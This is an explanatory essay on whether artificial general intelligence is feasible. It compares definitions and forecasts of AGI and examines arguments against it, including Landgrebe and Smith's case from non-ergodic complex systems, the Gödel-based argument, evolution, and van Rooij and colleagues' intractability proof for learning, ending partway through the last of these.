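# Is artificial general intelligence too hard to build? Judgements of difficulty and how they have fared

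## What "artificial general intelligence" and "infeasible" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. "General" distinguishes it from systems with a single skill, such as a chess program. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether anyone can build AGI and, if so, how soon. Some hold that no computer could ever have general intelligence. Others think that current methods cannot produce it, or that the work will take many decades. Many of the people who build today's systems, however, expect AGI within a few years.

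The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is newer than the ambition to build thinking machines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, described its origin on the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). A former colleague, Ben Goertzel, was planning a book about that ambition at a time when a typical AI system did only one task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Legg suggested putting the word "general" in the name. (A 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the term, but neither of them knew that.) Legg meant it as the name of a field of study, but people online soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a thing to be built, and nobody had defined what that thing was.

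### The systems in dispute

Most of the argument today concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next fragment of a text, then adjust the numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers get more out of the finished model by letting it work at length before it answers (test-time compute) and by surrounding it with software that lets it run programs, search files and carry on for many steps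 (agent scaffolding). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names these four methods as the drivers of progress. Developers don't write down a theory of how to think at any stage, which is why many arguments against AGI are about learning from data.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems scored by the share solved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The best systems then all score near the top, and the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task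 that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That figure is for software tasks and does not measure how the model would do at contract law or hospital administration. Definitions of AGI differ in how much of that other work they include.

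### Three definitions of AGI

The broadest definition in common use comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and excludes only tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the machines would not have to be in use.

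The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters, uses a narrower definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if professionals become more productive with AI. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that such a system exists, so their forecasts also depend on how quickly they expect their colleagues to recognise it.

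Legg defines "Minimal AGI", without reference to economics, as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg gave a similar definition in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Legg sets the bar no higher because a higher one would exclude many people, whom we do consider generally intelligent. Legg proposes a test in two stages. The system is first given perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people with full access to the system's internals spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physics and composing great symphonies.

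Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, thinks this bar is too low. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he calls it "far less ambitious" than what the field took for granted before the excitement over LLMs, when AGI meant more than beating ordinary people. That is a fair criticism of the level of skill Legg's test requires, but the test is strict about breadth. It allows no failures, whereas LEAP's definition allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in every occupation. DeepMind's own usage has since moved towards the higher bar. When the company opened a forum for essays on AGI in September 2026, its launch essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg said at the time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

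An invented example shows how far these definitions can come apart. Suppose that in 2030 a company sells an AI service called Clerk. In every desk job, from accounting to patent law, Clerk does 95 of every 100 tasks better than nine professionals out of ten, and it costs twice as much to run as the person it replaces. It has no body. It also has an odd weakness: given a diagram of circles joined by lines, it often miscounts the lines that meet at one circle. (Legg described a weakness of this kind in the systems of late 2025.)

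Clerk easily meets LEAP's definition of AGI. It is not high-level machine intelligence, because it costs more than a human worker and cannot wire a house. Nor is it Minimal AGI, because it fails at counting lines, which almost any adult can do. If the company fixed this and every similar gap, but the new version did professional work only as well as an average employee, it would pass Legg's test for Minimal AGI but fail LEAP's. The two definitions therefore can't be ranked as "weak" and "strong", because a system can meet either one first.

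Wording can change the answers even where the definitions barely differ. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", which they defined as the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think full automation requires. That is a poor explanation, because the survey also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in the question about occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Respondents may have become more cautious because they had just been asked to picture surgeons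 and lorry drivers losing their work.

### Three claims that "AGI is infeasible" can make

"Infeasible" is at least as ambiguous as "AGI". In its strongest sense it means impossible in principle for any computer, whatever the method, time or money. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), on the ground that mathematics, and therefore computers, cannot capture the behaviour of complex systems such as the brain. They call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what is possible and applies to every machine, so one working AGI would refute it. Without one, a critic has to find a fault in the argument or give good reason to think that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain produces intelligence. The usual appeal to the human brain, as proof that ordinary matter can have general intelligence, does not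 settle the question alone, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains are intelligent and deny only that computers can be. Record benchmark scores do not settle it either, because a machine may excel at any number of particular tasks and still lack the general ability that they have in mind.

A person can reject all of that and still hold that AGI is infeasible by a particular method, for instance that no system will reach it by learning from data. A system that did reach it that way, or an error in the argument for the limit, would count against this claim. If the claim is true, other methods might still work, such as simulating a brain in detail or combining learning with hand-written rules. A practical weakness of such claims is that methods change while their names stay the same. Someone who said a few years ago that "language models" could not reason may have meant systems that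 only predict text, but today's language models also go through reinforcement learning and run programs. Whether their success refutes the old claim depends on exactly what it ruled out, and often nobody wrote that down.

The most modest claim is that AGI is infeasible in the foreseeable future, meaning that it is possible but should not be expected for decades or longer. This is the easiest of these claims to test before AGI exists, because evidence against it can build up gradually as milestones thought to be far off arrive early, and evidence for it can build up as milestones slip.

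If AGI is impossible in principle, then no method will produce it and it will not come soon. But a convincing reply to Landgrebe and Smith would show only that AGI is possible, and it could still be a century away or beyond current tools. Finding an error in a proof about learning from data would remove one reason for pessimism about that method, but would not show that the method works, or works soon. A run of early milestones would count against forecasts of a long wait, but would not answer an argument from mathematics. The arrival of AGI itself would refute both the claim that it is impossible and the claim that it is far off, but would refute the claim about a method only if that method had built it.

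Survey researchers use the word differently. Grace and colleagues call a task "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A task that is "not feasible" by this standard may still become feasible later.

### From a judgement of difficulty to a date

"AGI is fantastically hard" is a judgement of difficulty. It gives no date, so whether AGI exists by a given year can't prove it wrong. "There is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050" is a dated forecast, which people can score for accuracy, at least once enough forecasts of the same kind have come due. Turning a judgement of difficulty into a dated forecast requires assumptions about how much effort will go into the problem, how fast that effort will grow, and whether AI will speed up the research.

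Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often differ mainly because of those further assumptions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil traced their disagreement mainly to the likelihood of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that, even on a fixed stock of computers, years of progress fit into months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Neither number measures how hard general intelligence is to build. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person may expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still think AGI is far off, because they doubt that the scores track progress towards it. It gives Erdil as an example.

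Many of the dates in this debate are median forecasts. For a group, the median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. For one person, it is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. LEAP's experts gave a median year of 2050, but this was conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat those two medians as one person's views, that person's chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That chance reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058, judging from the 75% chance (again conditional) that the experts gave for 2065. The median alone doesn't show how wide the spread is. The same experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039.

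The form of the question matters too. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first way of asking put the 50% point 17 years ahead and the second put it 34 years ahead. (Their headline date of 2047 is not strictly a median of people's answers. They fitted a probability curve to each person's replies, averaged the curves, and read off where the average crossed 50%.)

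Legg's forecast is a median in the one-person sense. In December 2025 he gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. The table lists that forecast beside others from 2026.

| Who | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines will still not rule the world* | October 2026 | AGI on any machine | Never |
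| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Shane Legg, in The Decoder | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |

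The dates are not strictly comparable because they refer to different events. Legg and Erdil could both be right if a system with ordinary human abilities appeared in 2027 and the automation of all work took another thirteen years. Even "never" and "2050" do not quite contradict each other, because Landgrebe and Smith could deny that a system meeting LEAP's definition had general intelligence by pointing to the tasks it still failed. But definitions explain only part of the spread. Sarma and colleagues found that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are held constant, even among people with similar training in the same organisations.

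## The view that no computer can have general intelligence

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have made the fullest recent case for this view. They set it out in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), and defended it against critics in their October 2026 paper. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". An older argument with a similar conclusion is based on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. The main opposing argument is based on the human brain, which evolved without a designer.

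### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body and brain in its surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means, roughly, that averages are a poor guide to what any one of them will do.
3. Mathematics cannot adequately model such systems.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.

It would follow that no computer can reproduce what the brain does, however fast the computer is.

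Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems, and gives the weather and the stock market as examples. The parts of such systems come and go, and how they interact depends on what kind of part each one is. Several physical forces act on them together. A supply of energy keeps the systems from settling down, their boundary with their surroundings shifts, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones later. The systems are also non-ergodic.

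An earlier version of the argument concerned conversation. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) held that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it, and that AGI would have to. The book added that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" the data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. That claim has fared badly. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, noted in a reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), that ChatGPT arguably did this already, although he doubted that it understood anything. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a chatbot only computes a likely continuation of a text and knows nothing about the world. But the book's claim was about appropriate responses, and a program can give those whether or not it understands them.

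### The gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, *Why machines will still not rule the world* gives the condition as:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X along a single history as the time T gets longer and longer. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once each both average about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average along a single history never settles on a value.

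Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. A player tosses a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round.

Now take four players who start with $100 each and who, between them, get every possible result of two tosses. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which is growth of 5% a round, but three of the four have lost money. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds a typical player's wealth changes by a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the typical player has 52 cents, but a few enormous winners raise the average over all possible players to about $13,150.

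An AI model's low average error on its training examples is good evidence about how it will do on new cases only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often in use as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it deals with are non-ergodic, so the cases a model is used on will always differ from those it was trained on. If they are right, a low training error guarantees nothing about later performance.

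### Learning when conditions change

The gamble is an awkward example for them, because a very short program can play it well. If players may stake part of their wealth instead of all of it, a program that always stakes a quarter multiplies its total wealth by 1.125 after heads and by 0.9 after tails. Its long-run growth factor is √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006, or about 0.6% a round, and no other fixed share does better. Starting from $100, it will typically have about $186 after 100 rounds. Wealth in this game is still non-ergodic, but the program does well because the odds of the coin never change and it needs no other information.

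Landgrebe and Smith reply in advance that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they think lack the recurrent patterns. Real life does rarely offer fixed odds, but this reply changes the argument, because a lack of recurrent patterns is not the same as non-ergodicity. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%, and someone draws one and tosses it forever. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but each history settles at 30% or 70%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition. After a thousand tosses, a program can still estimate the odds for the rest almost exactly.

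Learning fails when conditions change without any earlier sign. This happens in real complex systems, but many of their patterns last. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but Simon suggests that they are still the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. A model without a guarantee may succeed even though nobody can prove beforehand that it will, just as a newly qualified doctor may.

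People also have to learn from a limited past. A brain has its own experience and whatever evolution built into it, and both come from a world that has since changed. Landgrebe and Smith accept in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the brain can nonetheless respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. If a limited past is enough to equip a brain for new situations, non-ergodicity alone can't rule out machine learning. If brains have some further means of coping, Landgrebe and Smith have to identify it and show that computers cannot have it.

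Simon makes a similar point about the word "cope". Individuals do not cope especially well with hurricanes or stock market crashes. They get by on rough and often mistaken ideas of what will happen. If that counts as coping, a computer with a rough model may cope too. Otherwise, people can't cope either, so coping is no test of human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith make one prediction that others can check. They expect tests with fresh material to show machines failing on "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes). Taken literally, this was already false when they wrote it. Almost any paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and in 2026 AI systems found proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. Perhaps they mean sequences of a new *kind*. The proofs count against that reading too, though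 less decisively, because mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check whether a proof follows them. No such check exists for calming a frightened child. Landgrebe and Smith could narrow their prediction to situations like that, but the one they published is much broader.

### Copying a brain and matching what it does

Even if the four premises are true and no one can model the brain, someone might build general intelligence in another way. The book rules this out with a further premise, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system".

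Rapaport thinks the argument fails here, because AGI needs only to *simulate* behaviour, not *emulate* it. In Rapaport's terms, simulating a behaviour means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, while emulating it also requires going through the same internal steps. The simulation need only be approximate, since human abilities vary and people make mistakes. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

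Simon's version of the objection uses hurricanes again. Predicting where a particular hurricane will make landfall requires an accurate model of that hurricane, but generating a realistic one on a computer requires only a model of how hurricanes behave in general. A project to upload a particular person's mind might need the first kind of model. An AGI would be a new intelligent system that need not match any existing person.

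Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect copy. Their claim, they say, is that nobody knows how to model even a parrot solving an unfamiliar problem, at any level of exactness. In the 2026 paper they also argue that intelligence depends on the whole system working, because drugs and psychiatric illness impair thinking by disturbing only part of the brain. That shows that human brains depend on their parts. It doesn't show that every intelligent system needs the same parts. A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, and aircraft have no feathers. (Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.")

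They also accept that LLMs are partial models of a complex system, good enough to produce mostly correct grammar. The models learned that grammar in training, without anyone writing it out in equations. Once partial models can do some of what the brain does, one has to find out by trial how much more they can do, and the premise that complete models are unobtainable is no longer enough to rule out general intelligence in a computer.

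Even if intelligence does require a complex system, Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. The training of a neural network has several of the book's seven features. The network's internal numbers keep changing, small differences can lead to different results, and training often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one. But if the output is good enough, it is hard to see why an employer, or anyone using the definitions of AGI in the previous section, should care about the difference.

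### Unknown mathematics and impossible mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and the book compares this with the halting problem. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof is by contradiction. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

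Rapaport points out that the book contains no comparable proof. It shows at most that nobody now knows the mathematics for modelling complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody ever will by appealing to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. But even great physicists are poor authorities on what mathematicians will never discover, just as our hunter-gatherer ancestors, Rapaport remarks, could not have imagined calculus.

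Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a mathematical or logical argument could fully establish that cognition is not computable. He concedes that there may be no way to give one, because "cognition" has no precise mathematical definition. Landgrebe and Smith, whose book makes a comparison with perpetual motion machines, could reply that engineers reject those machines without a proof of that kind. But a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, whereas no established law forbids an intelligent machine.

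The 2026 paper's thesis covers every machine, but it describes the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", which is a less sweeping claim. If a suitable program exists but people can't find it, AGI is still possible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith expect everyone to fail to find such a program, and their reasons must be weighed against evidence about how well the search is going.

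### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for basic arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there is some sentence the rules can neither prove nor disprove. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved by these rules". If G were false, the rules could prove it, and so could prove something false. So if the rules prove only truths, G is true and they cannot prove it.

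Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Any computer works by formal rules, so if it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human can nevertheless see that G is true, so no computer can be a complete model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in 1989. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if the argument succeeds, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle.

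The standard reply is that people cannot see as much as Lucas supposed. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the rules are consistent, G is true. A computer can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the rules are consistent, which Gödel showed the system cannot prove about itself. Most mathematicians are confident that the rules of simple arithmetic are consistent, but nobody could be confident of this for a program complicated enough to match human reasoning.

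Another reply is that each system is limited only with respect to its own sentence. As Rapaport notes, a different computer could prove that the first one's G was unprovable and recognise G as true. The second computer would have its own sentence that it could not prove, but people seem to have a similar limit. For example, everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence".

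People also make mistakes. Gödel's theorem is about consistent systems, and there is little reason to think that human reasoning is consistent. Turing observed in 1951 that a mathematician's errors may be an unavoidable consequence of "sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method". A machine that guesses, and is sometimes wrong, can assert its own G just as a person can.

Even if all these replies failed, the argument would have little bearing on AGI as people now define it, because none of the usual definitions requires a machine to prove one peculiar sentence about its own rules. Lucas's target was also narrower. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on the original article, Lucas (2003) recalled that the article "was intended to show that minds were not Turing machines", the idealised computers that Turing described. Lucas accepted that people might one day make something out of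 silicon with a mind of its own.

### The brain as a physical system

The simplest argument that AGI is possible is that brains are physical and have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith, who describe themselves as strict materialists, accept both points, so the dispute is over whether a computer could also have general intelligence.

Some people try to settle the question with the universal approximation theorem. In 1989, George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a simple neural network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this guarantees only that suitable settings of the network exist. The theorem does not show that training on a limited number of examples will find them, and the argument assumes that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function.

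A stronger argument uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physical systems, proposing that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite one. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in his strict sense, though it can approximate them, often impractically slowly. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, some program would behave as a brain does.

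*Why machines will still not rule the world* raises three objections. The principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Using it would require the equations for a brain and the exact starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open and changing environment.

The principle is indeed unproved, but this matters little here, because Landgrebe and Smith say they do *not* claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. The difficulty of measurement is a strong objection to building AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but as an objection to AGI in general it again relies on the assumption that copying is the only way. The complaint about prediction is too demanding, because human brains can't predict an open environment either.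 An exact simulation of a brain would respond to new situations as well as the original does, and Landgrebe and Smith's own account of intelligence requires no more than that.

So the principle, if true, supports the claim that a suitable program exists. It offers no help in finding one.

### Evolution as evidence

Evolution produced a brain without a model of what it was producing. This bears directly on the premise that engineers need a mathematical model of intelligence before they can create it. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport recounts how R. MacKenzie Beverley, a critic of Charles Darwin, complained that the theory implied that a perfect machine could be built without knowing how to build it. Beverley meant this as a refutation, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it accurately described both natural selection and computing.

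Landgrebe and Smith respond that engineers could not set up such a process, because nobody has a mathematical model of evolution. But farmers bred dogs and wheat for thousands of years without such a model. Selection requires variation and some way of keeping what works, and a person can supply both without understanding the result.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers drew a bolder conclusion from evolution. They argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so before long. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it.

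Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a flaw in the step from "evolution did it" to "it can't be very hard". They describe two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the other, the path has so many obstacles that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In both worlds, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't tell directly from our own ancestry which world we are in. This bias in the evidence is called an observation selection effect.

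The effect weakens the inference that intelligence is easy to produce, and so that AGI will come soon. It does not weaken the case that AGI is possible, because one success, however lucky, is enough to show that matter can be intelligent.

How much it weakens that inference depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the "self-indication assumption", people should treat their own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. There are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so the assumption favours that possibility. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some will find hard to accept. Those who reject the assumption have to look at details that the selection effect distorts less, such as abilities that evolved independently in several branches of life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude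 that these details are still consistent with intelligence being extraordinarily hard to evolve. But the details rule out many specific ways in which it might have been hard, so evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

They also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on computers. They put the number of neurons in all animals alive at any one time at about 10²⁵, most of them in insects. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with a simple model that needs 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, would take 10³⁷ operations a second. With simpler or more detailed models, the estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The most powerful supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶, and they judged that another century of the usual improvement in computer chips would not close the gap.

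An engineer could skip much of this, because much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and saw no good way to choose between those figures. A saving of 25 orders would reduce even their highest estimate to 10¹⁹ operations a second, only a thousand times what that supercomputer could do. If the saving were 5 orders, their lowest estimate would still be ten billion times the supercomputer's speed.

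## The view that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data in feasible time

Learning from data is a way to search for an intelligent program without repeating evolution, but the search could take far too long even if a suitable program exists. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit alleged and found that a surprisingly large number are versions of this one.

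Most people who voice this worry do so informally. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and four co-authors tried to prove it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) presents what they call the Ingenia theorem, named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build AGI by machine learning. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so AGI is possible in principle, but they argue that nobody can produce it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

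### Intractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and intractable if no such method exists. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and that number doubles each time the input grows by one.

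A standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n yes/no choices, and each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "invite Ann, or don't invite Bob, or invite Carol". The task is to determine whether any guest list satisfies every condition. A computer can check a proposed list quickly, but there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time make up the class NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is an open question known as "P versus NP". Most computer scientists think none exists, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

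A reduction is a way of solving one problem with a solver for another. Anyone with a machine that squares numbers quickly can also multiply quickly, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, and adding, subtracting and dividing by 4 are quick. The reasoning also works in reverse. If someone proved that multiplication is always slow, no fast squaring machine could exist. Van Rooij and colleagues apply this reverse reasoning to machine learning instead of squaring.

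### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and behaviours. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits (zeros and ones), with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than K bits that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

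Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, so the left side is how often it does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the score from picking behaviours at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10, that score is 1%. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, and may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia therefore meets the requirement if she occasionally produces an AI that is slightly more human-like than one that picks behaviours at random.

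Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that her data contain no errors, that sampling takes no resources, and that she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They argue that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. The examples are strings of n bits, each with a yes/no label. The solver knows in advance that one of two things is true:

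- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. (Its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.)

The task is to determine which case holds. This can be hard even though the cases are so far apart, because in the perfect case the good program may be one among roughly 2ᵏ candidates, and the examples don't show where to look. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

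Now suppose that somebody had a fast learning method that solved AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times, so that it produces many candidate programs.
3. Test each candidate on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best one clearly beats 50%, and "chance" if it doesn't.

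Suppose the method produces a program that gets 55% of labels right in one run out of ten. In the perfect case, the probability that 44 runs all fail is under 1%. Testing each program on 10,000 fresh examples gives a typical error of half a percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish 55% from 50%. In the chance case, no program within the length limit can do better than about 50%, so none of the candidates will score near 55%. The runs and tests together take polynomial time, so a fast learning method would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. If Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be too.

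The proof depends on the length limit. In the chance case, a program much longer than k bits might still get the labels right. A learning method allowed to return such a program could score well in both cases, and the test would no longer distinguish them, so the proof as stated doesn't cover that method. Developers of neural networks have no reason to keep to the shortest length at which a solution exists, and they routinely make networks larger than the task needs.

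### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity will "necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources". They think it astronomically unlikely that a system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, and they call existing systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, which also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece, because if making and combining the pieces took few resources, so would solving the whole problem.

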